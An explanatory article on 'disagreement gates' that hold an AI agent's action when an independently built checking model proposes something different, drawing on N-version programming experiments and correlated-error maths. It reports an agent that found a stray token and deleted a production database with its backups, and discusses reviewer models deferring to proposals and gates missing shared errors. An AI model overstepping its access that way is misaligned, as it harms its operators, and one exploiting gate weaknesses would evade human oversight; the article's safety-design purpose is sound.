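# Blocking AI agents' actions when independently built models disagree

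## How a disagreement gate works

A disagreement gate is a safety mechanism for AI agents that holds back one model's proposed action when a second, separately built model, working from the same information, proposes something too different. The idea comes from fault-tolerant computing, which detects faults by comparing the outputs of several machines or programs doing the same job. A gate is less useful the more often the two models make the same mistake, because a shared mistake produces no disagreement.

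Suppose a company runs an agent with access to its cloud account, and an engineer tells it to delete the old backups because storage is running out. The account holds a full copy of the customer database from January and a smaller copy for every night since. Each nightly copy records only what has changed since January, so none of them can restore the database without the full copy. The agent's model sorts the files by date and proposes to delete everything older than thirty days, including the January copy. Before anything runs, a model from another laboratory receives the same request and file listing and makes its own proposal, to delete the nightly copies older than thirty days but keep the January one. Because the two proposals differ, the gate holds the deletion until a person has looked at it.

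Agents have made comparable mistakes on real systems. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses rely on. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of the hosting company, Railway, which later recovered the data. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a command deleting a storage volume. Because the token was valid, Railway's interface treated the command like any other. A permission check establishes that the caller may delete things, but not whether anyone wanted this particular volume deleted, and a disagreement gate is meant to fill that gap.

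### From request to execution

An agent, roughly as OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* defines it, is a system that observes its environment and acts on it with partial autonomy, using tools when its goal requires them. It usually acts through tool calls. In *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software, a tool call consists of a tool's name and a set of arguments, such as "delete files" and a list of file names. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model proposes a command, the surrounding software (the harness) runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. A gate acts after the model proposes a command and before the harness runs it.

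Many products already ask a person to approve an agent's actions before they run. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts, and a reviewer who approves nearly everything may well have stopped reading. A disagreement gate would ask a person to review only the actions on which the models disagree.

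Both models first need the same request, standing instructions and results from earlier tool calls. If only one of them has the note explaining how the nightly copies depend on January's, they may disagree simply because the other lacks it. Deciding what to leave out is harder. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, uses "context independence" to mean that a reviewer has no access to the conversation that produced the work. An agent can easily meet that condition at its first step. By the twentieth, most of the context consists of results from searches that the acting model chose to run, so its choices also shape what the checking model reads.

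Each model then produces a proposal. The *acting model* proposes the action that will go ahead unless the gate stops it, and the *checking model* proposes an action to compare it with. A *comparator* decides whether the two proposals count as the same action. This is simple for two lists of file names but harder for two shell commands, because commands with different wording can have the same effect, and one misplaced wildcard can make nearly identical commands do very different things. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) suggest reducing outputs to a common decision space, such as a short menu of high-level commands, before comparing them.

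A *decision rule* determines, from the comparator's result, whether the action runs or is held. The simplest rule holds every action that produces a mismatch, though a company might well apply it only to deletions and payments. A held action goes to *escalation*, where a person, another model or a stricter check reviews it.

*HGC* (2026), a design for controlling agents from several providers, separates approving an action from sending it. Approval applies to one exact version of the request. The software checks authority again immediately before sending the request, and sends it at most once. In the backup example, approval should cover the files that the two models compared, not whatever files match "older than thirty days" an hour later.

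None of this helps if the agent can reach the account another way. The PocketOS agent did so with a stray token it found, and a gate that covered only the official deletion tool would not have checked the command. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) therefore lets only a separate execution component change the system, not the proposing model or the checking models.

### Separate proposals or review

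The checking model in the example never saw the acting model's plan. We'll call this the separate-proposal design. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) outlines a version in which several different models each derive an action with reasons, and the system certifies execution only if enough of the actions are equivalent. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a related working system, in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic receive the same context separately and vote on which research idea to try next and whether to keep a code change. A single model handles the lower-stakes work.

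In the review design, the checking model reads the acting model's proposal and judges it. In one configuration of *OperAItor* (2026), an agent for running chemical plants, a second model call checks the proposed intervention against written criteria, and if it rejects the proposal, the plant receives no new command. He and Yu also use review. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the running example, an agent short of disk space finds a folder of backups labelled "active", takes the word to mean backups still in preparation, and sets out to delete the only usable restore points. On held-out trials from their 500 test scenarios, a single reviewer approved 18.5% of unsafe proposals, while a panel of reviewing models approved 0.3%. The panel also had specialised roles, weighted votes and vetoes, so the improvement cannot be attributed solely to the models' different origins.

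Review has the advantage that a reviewer can accept a sensible plan it hadn't thought of. This matters because two sensible plans for, say, clearing storage may look nothing alike. But seeing the proposal may also sway the reviewer. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) looked at questions that the reviewer had answered correctly on its own and the other model had got wrong. After reading the other model's answer, the reviewer was right on only 42% of them. When the reviewer also saw its own earlier answer, the figure was 77% or 79%, depending on which answer came first.

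In one variant, the prompt told the reviewer to solve the question first but also contained the other model's solution, and this did not fix the problem. On knowledge questions where the reviewer did commit to an answer, that answer matched the one it had reached alone only about two-thirds of the time. When the two differed, the committed answer was the other model's more than half the time. The reviewer therefore has to answer in a separate call that does not contain the proposal.

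These were exam-style questions, and the original review prompt told the reviewer to retain a correct solution, which favours deference. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) compared 8,000 independent answers with 24,000 reviews, but its reviewers also saw a justification and worked in a different role, so a gap between the two measures can't be attributed to seeing the answer alone. Still, the direction of the effect matters more for actions than for exam questions, because an agent's proposal normally comes with a plausible explanation.

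### Six outcomes

With separate proposals, and a comparator that makes no mistakes of its own, every request ends in one of six ways.

| The two proposals | In the backup example | Gate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, same action | Both delete only nightly copies older than thirty days | Runs it | Correct pass |
| Both right, different actions | The acting model deletes those copies; the checking model asks the engineer for a cut-off date first | Holds it | False alarm |
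| Only the checking model wrong | The acting model spares the January copy; the checking model would delete it | Holds it | False alarm |
| Only the acting model wrong | The acting model would delete the January copy; the checking model spares it | Holds it | Caught |
| Both wrong, in different ways | The acting model would delete the January copy; the checking model would delete last week's copies | Holds it | Caught |
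| Both wrong, in the same way | Both would delete everything older than thirty days | Runs it | Missed |

The catch rate is the share of the acting model's wrong actions that the gate stops. A false alarm is an acceptable action that the gate holds. When only the checking model is wrong, the result is a false alarm, which wastes time but does not lower the catch rate.

The most common nuisance may be pairs of proposals that differ but are both right, since models vary in how cautious they are. *DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether ten models would act or do something more cautious, such as ask first, in the same scenarios. Their agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ji and colleagues ran two models in the same harness and found that DeepSeek-v4 asked a clarifying question in 1.7% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 38.3%. A gate built from that pair would hold many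 actions merely because one model asks more often, though some of those holds would be justified.

Agents go wrong most often when requests are vague. In tests by Ji and colleagues, when the instruction named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several objects, that figure fell to 8.6%, and the agents changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. The models tested are well behind today's best, but "delete the old backups" is this kind of instruction. The study scored each agent alone, so it doesn't show whether two agents would choose different objects, which a gate would catch, or the same wrong one.

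When both models are wrong in different ways, the gate blocks the action almost by luck. The danger then lies in how the disagreement is resolved, because anyone who runs the checking model's proposal instead will lose last week's backups.

In the review design, the checking model doesn't propose an action of its own. It approves or rejects an action that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes instead of six. A miss is easier in this design because the reviewer only has to overlook a bad deletion, whereas a model making a separate proposal would have to come up with the same deletion itself.

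### Why a mismatch is enough

Engineers use redundant versions of a system to mask or detect errors. *Masking* means taking a vote among the versions so that the output is right even if one is wrong. *Detection* means using a mismatch between versions to learn that at least one may be wrong, without deciding which.

deVadoss and Artzt propose masking for AI. Several models receive the same input, each proposes an action, and the majority overrides the rest. They take over a classical result about components that can fail in arbitrary ways, by which a system needs four modules to tolerate one faulty one and seven to tolerate two. In one of their illustrations, four of a self-driving car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag while the fifth takes it for a person and votes to brake. The car drives on. That is the right result if the four are right. If the fifth is right,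 the vote has thrown away the only warning there was.

A disagreement gate requires much less than a vote. Two models are enough, although they can't form a majority when they disagree, and nobody has to know immediately which of them is right. The engineer can check that later by opening the file listing. Because the gate only delays the action, it suits cases where a delay is tolerable. Deleting old backups can usually wait until the afternoon, at least if the disk has some room left. A car approaching a possible pedestrian cannot wait for escalation, which is why its designers want a vote. The chemical plant in *OperAItor* falls somewhere between, because its ordinary controls and protective functions keep running when the reviewer rejects a command.

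*Closing the Auto-Research Loop* combines the two methods. Its three models decide by majority, but a human scientist breaks the tie when the models disagree about direction.

### Failure independence

Everything so far depends on the last row of the table. Two models have *failure independence* when one model's failure on a request doesn't make the other more likely to fail on it. For example, learning that the acting model botched the backup request should not change the odds that the checking model fails on it too.

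Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of requests. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on about one request in 400, and a gate that compares their separate proposals stops at least 95% of bad actions. If both models fail on the same requests and propose the same bad action each time, the gate stops none. In that case the checking model's mistakes also raise no false alarms, so the gate appears to work well from outside, which makes a lack of alarms poor evidence that a gate is working.

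Independently built models are still likely to make some of the same errors. In the backup example, the obvious approach is to sort the files by date, but the most important file happens to be the oldest. A model from another laboratory would see the same files and has probably read many of the same tutorials on clearing disk space, so it may make the same mistake. Song defines "model independence" as requiring only a different model, typically from a different developer, and notes that this guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) concludes that designers should count the paths to a decision that do not share a source of failure, rather than the agents that approve.

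Engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that gave AI coding agents the specification from the classic N-version study.

Song's own experiment shows how hard it is to attribute a benefit to independence. The experiment planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. One review by the model that wrote the pieces, plus one by a model from another developer, found 56.7% of the errors. Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. Finding planted errors in a document is also a different task from proposing an agent's next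 action.

The gate can still catch an error when both models fail. If both mishandle the backups but pick different files, the gate blocks the deletion. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) therefore treats support for the same invalid action as the quantity that matters for safety. For a gate with two models, that is the chance that both list the January copy for deletion.

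## Failures shared by independently written programs

Software engineers compared independently written programs decades before anyone compared language models. In 1977, Avizienis and Chen proposed N-version programming as a software counterpart to running several copies of a hardware component and taking a vote on their outputs. Copies of a program all contain the same bugs, so separate teams each write a version from the same specification.

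If independently written versions of a program failed independently, a few of them together could be far more reliable than any one alone. Some engineers therefore hoped to spend less on testing each version, and a few aircraft and railway systems already ran programs in pairs. But by the mid-1980s, several experiments had used the method without testing whether failures were independent. Two of them counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed, so they would have missed any error the versions shared.

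### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported an experiment to test whether independently written programs fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification. The program reads up to 100 points representing radar echoes, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results, of which 240 are intermediate and one is the launch decision.

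The specification came from an aerospace company. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in it, which Knight and Leveson removed. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other but let them use any reference book. Students emailed their questions, and if one revealed a flaw in the specification, every student received the answer.

Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson drew a different set for each program, because a common set would have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A difference in any of the 241 results counted as a failure.

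Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. The worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Exactly two failed on 551 of these inputs, three on 343, and four on 242. Eight programs failed on two of the inputs.

To see how many joint failures independence predicts, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. The chance that no program fails on an input, P₀, is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). The chance that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum of P₀pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the programs. What remains, P = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the chance of a joint failure. With the failure rates in the paper, this comes to about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of what happened. Knight and Leveson expressed the gap in standard deviations:

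z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

Here K is the observed number of joint failures and n is the number of inputs. They got 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level. Their conclusion was narrower than its reputation suggests. They wrote that it applied only to this one program, and that it did not mean N-version programming fails, only that its reliability may be lower than it would be if failures were independent.

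For a gate, the relevant rate is how often a second program fails on an input where the first has failed, which can be calculated from the same tables. The 27 programs failed 18,962 times in all. If you pick one of those failures at random and then one of the other 26 programs at random, the chance that the second program also failed on that input is about 1.8%, or one in 54. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been about one in 1,900. Even in this experiment, which discredited the assumption of independence, comparing two programs would have exposed at least 98% of the failures.

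That average is too favorable, because the worst program accounts for half of all the failures, and no other program shared at least 87% of its failures. Some pairs would have made very poor gates. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. A gate made from those two might have caught none of version 8's failures. A gate that paired version 8 with version 12, also from Irvine, would have caught at least 322.

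### The dispute

Supporters of N-version programming objected, especially Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, Kelly, Lyu and Joseph. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after their first paper on the experiment.

The critics thought the programs were a casual classroom exercise, written by students working alone during term, whereas UCLA had paid teams of two to work through a summer. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed on average 0.07% of the time, against 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they granted that UCLA's inputs might have been chosen to be difficult. One of their students had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, but this student's failures still coincided with those of a student at the other university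 who had none.

Joseph and others also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. The reply was that the students had already tested their own programs, and that the 200 tests only determined whether a program could enter the experiment. More testing might not have helped much. In UCLA's six-language experiment, the 82 faults removed before acceptance included one identical pair. Testing after acceptance found five more faults, again including one identical pair. These numbers are very small, but they fit the idea that testing removes individual mistakes first and leaves shared misunderstandings behind.

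The specification was six pages long, while UCLA's was 64. Avizienis and Lyu took this as a sign that the task was too small for the programs to differ much. But UCLA's specification was longer partly because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves programmers less freedom to differ.

The critics' main claim was that their own experiments had produced different results. Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the question of independence. They said that UCLA had counted faults in the source code and had never tested whether failures coincided. A NASA study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, did make that comparison. It used twenty versions of an aerospace program, which sixty programmers from four universities developed and certified. Kelly took part in the study, and according to Knight and Leveson it reached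 the same conclusion as theirs.

Joseph objected that a group of versions produces a wrong result only if the versions make *similar* errors on the same input, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted any joint failure. Knight and Leveson answered that a system that produces no result has also failed, which is surely right for a flight computer. The objection matters more for a gate, which is supposed to stop when two models make different mistakes. The number of joint failures in the experiment is therefore an upper limit on how many a comparison of two programs would have missed.

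### Which mistakes coincided

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one of them fail on only eight inputs.

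Another mistake did cause programs to fail on the same inputs. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) re-examined the same 27 programs and found that apparently unrelated errors could also produce correlated failures. They attributed this to special cases among the inputs that cause trouble in several parts of a solution at once, which is roughly what Eckhardt and Lee's mathematical model had predicted. They also thought that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

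The missile task may account for part of the effect. Bishop (1995) explains in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that other values can hide an error. Many of the task's fifteen conditions are true if any one of a long list of point combinations passes a test, so a mistake about one combination changes nothing when another passes anyway. Different mistakes in different programs therefore tend to cause failures on the same inputs, where nothing else hides them. Bishop estimates that this could raise joint failures by one or two orders of magnitude, enough to account for Knight and Leveson's excess. But hidden errors can't explain all shared failures, because the NASA program offered little scope for them and its versions still failed together.

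Agents may well have a similar problem. If a model wrongly classifies the January backup as redundant, the error does no harm until someone asks the model to clear old backups. If the checking model has the same error, that request will trigger it in both models.

In the early experiments that Bishop reviews, the specification was the main source of shared faults. At KFK, the German nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, three versions of a reactor shutdown program had 104 faults, of which 12 came from the specification. After acceptance testing, 18 faults were left, and 10 came from the specification. Incomplete or ambiguous passages had forced the programmers to guess, and different programmers can make the same guess. In another project, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote versions of a reactor protection program, and all seven faults that remained when they compared the versions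 came from omissions or ambiguities in the specification. Five of these faults occurred in only one version, and the other two each occurred in two versions.

A request to an agent is usually a far worse specification than any of these. "Delete the old backups" leaves out the cut-off date and how the files depend on each other, and both models have to fill these gaps from the same few words. The second reactor project is somewhat encouraging because five of its seven gaps each led only one team to misread the specification, and comparing the programs exposes that kind of error. But seven faults in one small program are weak evidence of how two language models would read a vague sentence.

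Later projects reduced such faults by using more formal notations and a strict procedure for questions, in which a coordinator sent every correction to all the teams. The obvious equivalent for an agent is to ask the engineer what "old" means.

### Comparison as an error detector

Most of this research was about masking, where a vote has to deliver the right output. A smaller group of studies looked at detection. In the central one, Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990) used eight of the 27 missile programs to compare voting with self-checks, which are lines of code that test whether a program's results make sense as it runs. They hired 24 graduate students for a week and assigned three to each program to read it and write the checks. By Bishop's account, voting found 18 of 27 faults, the same number as self-checks, which took more work. The two methods tended to find different types of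 fault, so neither could replace the other.

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection*, by So, Lim and colleagues, later took four of the same programs and added formal inspection, in which a small team reads through the code together in a set order. Voting had exposed 11 errors in the four programs and self-checks had also exposed 11, while three two-person inspection teams found 14 between them. On average, a single team found less than half of the known errors. But one team noticed an error in version 6 that more than a million tests, the voting and the self-checks had all missed. A mismatch between the programs' outputs also gives little help in finding where the error is, as So and colleagues point out.

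*An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination* (Shimeall and Leveson, 1991) compared five techniques, including voting, ordinary functional testing and code reading. According to So and colleagues' summary, voting and functional testing detected the most errors, and each technique again tended to find different kinds of error. Bishop reports that in an earlier paper by the same two researchers, comparing versions found 123 of 270 faults.

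Both studies counted an error as detected only when a majority of the programs was right, so 18 out of 27 and 123 out of 270 don't exactly measure how often a gate would catch an error. If two of three programs share an error and the third is correct, the error wins the vote and the study records no detection, even though the outputs differed. Three different wrong answers also don't count as a detection, because there is no majority. A gate would hold the action in both cases.

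When researchers on the European reactor project retested early versions of their programs, their procedure was closer to a gate. They examined all three programs whenever any discrepancy appeared, and they found 31 of 33 faults. Bishop thinks the looser rule partly explains the better score. The researchers also corrected faults between tests, which reveals faults that other faults had masked, so the rule can't account for all of the improvement.

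These figures are hard to apply to actions because they count faults found over a whole series of tests. A fault that causes 300 failures counts as found if just one of them produces a mismatch, and the programmer can then correct it for good. A gate has only one chance to block each action. If both models choose to delete the January copy on Tuesday, the gate allows the deletion, even if they would have disagreed about a similar request on Wednesday.

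### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In June 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the missile specification to AI coding agents. Their *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* keeps the original wording, the 200 acceptance tests, the million inputs and the test statistic. It replaces the students with five agent products (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini, Cursor and OpenCode), which ran 23 models between them. Each model had to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. More than half of the rejected attempts did not deliver the requested program.

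Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed on the million inputs. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.20).

Nearly all of this comes from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should check this by finding the smallest circle that covers all three points, but many instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if every angle of the triangle is acute. But if the points lie nearly in a line, the circumcircle can be much larger than the smallest covering circle, and the program can then report that the points don't fit when they do. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by several vendors' agents, though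 none of the Codex programs failed.

A much smaller cluster of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification, which doesn't say whether a program should compare an angle directly or first subtract it from the full circle. The two methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic but not with the rounding that the specification prescribes. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used a different method from the reference program, so they failed in some borderline cases. Knight and Leveson were confident that none of the common faults they found involved ambiguity, because an earlier experiment had already debugged the specification, but it still contained this ambiguity forty years later.

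The agents did better than the students on the headline figure, with 3.7 times the expected number of joint failures rather than ten times. But that figure counts an input once whether two programs fail on it or twenty, so it hides the most important difference between the experiments. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. There were exactly 419 joint failures within each language, and no voting group of three failed more than 419 times. If 18 programs shared these failures, 5,406 groups would contain at least two of them, which is close to the 5,452 groups that failed at least once.

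| | Knight and Leveson | *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of all programs together | 18,962 | about 18,600 |
| Inputs with a joint failure | 1,255 | 429 |
| Joint failures expected under independence | about 126 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | about 18 |
| Chance that a random partner shares a random failure | about 1.8% | about 15% |

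The last row matters most for a gate, and the agents did about eight times worse on it than the students. In both experiments one bad program caused more than half of the failures, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The agent programs had one large overlap in their failures, rather than many small ones like the student programs.

Part of this overlap comes from using each model three times and several models from the same developer. Even so, of the 907 pairs of programs from different agent products, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Among the 221 pairs from the same product, 34 did. That is 10% against 15%, so changing product helped somewhat. (A different product doesn't always mean a different developer, since OpenCode ran some of Google's open models.)

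Ron and his co-authors also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group vote. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Voting removed almost every failure unique to one program, including thousands from the worst program, but it did not remove the circle mistake when two members of a group shared it. The groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, so practically all the remaining failures came from the shared mistake.

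### Twelve models on 224 problems

One missile specification is a narrow basis for conclusions about language models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests. They ran the rest on ordinary inputs and on edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted size.

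For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed. The overlap was significantly greater than chance for 65.9% of pairs on ordinary inputs and 71.8% on edge cases. The average excess rose from 2.04 standard deviations to 3.39. Some of that rise occurred because the score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge cases as ordinary inputs. Still, edge cases, such as the January copy in the backup example, are the kind of input on which a whole group of programs can fail because of the same omission.

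Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much voting improved reliability. A group counts as reliable on a problem if its majority passes every test. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. They divided each gain by the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. This ratio was 0.43 for groups of three, but only 0.27 when all three programs came from one model. Groups that mixed models reached 0.44. Mixing programming languages helped less, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference. The ratio depended heavily on which models were combined, and the best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59.

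No combination of models was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, had 0.97. Using the best model alone is therefore a reasonable first choice for anyone who wants correct programs. In the agent experiment, a single Codex program also did as well as any vote could.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most of these came from the same rule of thumb, which considered the overall size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues call this an illusion of diversity. It is less of an illusion for a gate, because programs that share a flawed idea but fail on different inputs still disagree on those inputs. But this protection is less dependable than it looks, since both programs may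 fail on the next input.

These models are well behind the current best, and the stronger ones had fewer errors in common with the others. But shared errors may not fade as models improve. The agents in the missile experiment were much newer, and more than a third of their accepted programs had the same mistake about circles.

### From votes to mismatches

The two studies from 2026 agree more in their findings than in their conclusions, since one recommends redundancy and the other warns against relying on it. Both reject the assumption that the programs fail independently, and in both a vote beats the average program but not the best one. They differ mostly in what they count. Outvoting one very bad program sharply reduces the average failures per million inputs but hardly changes the share of problems solved without a single error.

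Older experiments also show that redundancy can help a lot even when programs don't fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's own data, groups of three failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for single programs. In the NASA experiment, by Bishop's account, the average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single version, though the worst tenth of the groups improved by 20% or less. But nobody can calculate the size of the benefit from the failure rates of the individual programs.

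Bishop uses a simple model to show why a gate can be safer than a vote. Suppose each version is free of faults with probability p, and assume pessimistically that any two faulty versions fail alike. A vote among three versions is safe if at least two are free of faults, which has probability p²(3 − 2p). A pair that stops on any disagreement is safe unless both are faulty, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the vote has a 50% chance of being safe and the pair 75%. At p = 0.9, the figures are 97% and 99%. The gate's risk can be as low as a third of the vote's, because a group of three contains three pairs that might be wrong together and a gate with two models contains only one.

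The agent programs show a similar pattern. Under majority voting, 32% of the groups of three failed at least once, but only about 14% of the 1,128 possible pairs contained two programs that ever failed on the same input. A stricter gate that stops unless all three programs agree could have missed the circle mistake in about 5% of groups. Published voting results therefore tend to understate how many failures a check for disagreement would catch, though a mistake common enough to win votes will also get past some pairs.

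The finding about the best single model also does not apply to a gate in the same way. In a vote, two weaker models can overrule a stronger one that was right. With a gate, a company can keep its strongest model as the acting model, and a weaker checking model can delay an action but not replace it with a worse one. The drawback is false alarms. If only one of two equally reliable programs is wrong, half the time it is the checking program, and the gate stops an action that was fine.

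These experiments can't show how large that drawback would be for an agent. Each of the missile programs had to produce the same 241 true-or-false values, and Nogueira and colleagues threw out six problems because they allowed more than one valid output, as most requests to an agent do. The specifications were also far more precise than most instructions to agents. Nogueira and colleagues expect failures to overlap even more in ordinary software, where requirements are vaguer. But where the reactor teams' specification had gaps, the teams more often guessed differently than alike.

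## The probability that two models make the same mistake

How often a gate built from two models fails depends on how much their errors overlap, not just on their error rates. If each model is wrong on one action in ten, they might be wrong together on one action in ten, or never.

### The joint error formula

Let p₁ be the share of requests that the acting model gets wrong and p₂ the share that the checking model gets wrong. Then

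P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term, p₁p₂, is the overlap expected if the models failed independently. The second term is the remaining overlap, and it contains ρ, the error correlation. ρ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns, one for each model, with a 1 for every request that model got wrong and a 0 for every other request. The square roots are the standard deviations of the columns, and multiplying by them converts ρ back into a share of requests.

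The formula holds for any two models because it only rearranges the definition of correlation. It therefore can't predict the rate of joint errors without a measured ρ, and anyone with the data to measure ρ could count the joint errors directly. The formula is useful for separating the effect of the models being wrong often from the effect of their being wrong about the same things.

The two error rates limit how often both models can be wrong. P(both wrong) is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, because joint errors can't be more common than the more accurate model's errors. It can be as low as zero, unless the error rates add up to more than 100%, in which case it is at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply these limits to pairs of models that judge the same claims. They note that with error rates of 10% and 5%,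 independent models are both wrong 0.5% of the time and models whose errors fully overlap are both wrong 5% of the time, a tenfold difference at the same accuracy. The limits also restrict ρ, which can't exceed about 0.69 at those rates because at that value all of the more accurate model's errors are shared. A ρ of 0.3 is thus 44% of the highest possible value.

Gorbett and his co-authors study claims that are either true or false, so two models that are both wrong have always made the same mistake. An action can be wrong in many ways. For a gate that compares separate proposals, the joint error rate has to be multiplied by m, the chance that two wrong actions match when both models are wrong:

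P(missed) = m × P(both wrong)

catch rate = 1 − m × P(both wrong) / p₁

In the review design m is 1, because a reviewer can misjudge a bad action only by approving it. (There p₂ is the rate at which the reviewer misjudges proposals, which may be quite different from the rate at which it makes bad ones.)

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. The acting model is wrong on 50 of them, the checking model is wrong on 100, and ρ is 0.3. When both are wrong, suppose their proposals match 60% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula gives 24.6 actions on which both models are wrong, 5 from the first term and 19.6 from the second. The proposals match on 14.8 of these, and the gate misses them, so it catches 70% of the acting model's errors.

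| Overlap between the models' errors | Both wrong, per 1,000 actions | Missed | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the lowest possible) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Independent errors | 5 | 3 | 94% |
| ρ = 0.3 | 24.6 | 14.8 | 70% |
| Checking model shares every error (ρ ≈ 0.69) | 50 | 30 | 40% |

Someone who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect 3 bad actions to get through, but about 15 would. Swapping the two models' roles would not change this number, because a bad action gets through only when both models make the same mistake. It would change the number of false alarms, which are a separate problem.

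Correlation accounts for four-fifths of the joint errors in this example. Gorbett and colleagues attribute only about half to it in their tests, and they advise against choosing a checker mainly for its low correlation. But the models they tested were wrong on roughly a fifth of the claims, and at that error rate chance alone produces many joint errors. Correlation accounts for a larger share as errors get rarer. When two models have the same error rate p, the chance that the second is wrong on a request that the first got wrong is p + ρ(1 − p), which approaches ρ as p falls towards zero. With ρ at 0.3 and m at 0.6, a gate made from two equally accurate models therefore catches at most about 82% of errors, however accurate the models become, and only a lower ρ or m can raise that limit.

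The two are probably connected, because models misled by the same thing in a request have more reason to choose the same wrong action than models that both go wrong by coincidence. If the 19.6 extra joint errors in the example all matched and the 5 coincidental ones never did, the gate would catch 61% instead of 70%. So it would be safer to measure how often wrong actions match than to assume a value for m.

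### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains this with a model that assumes only that some inputs are harder than others. The programmers don't have to copy each other or misunderstand the specification in the same way.

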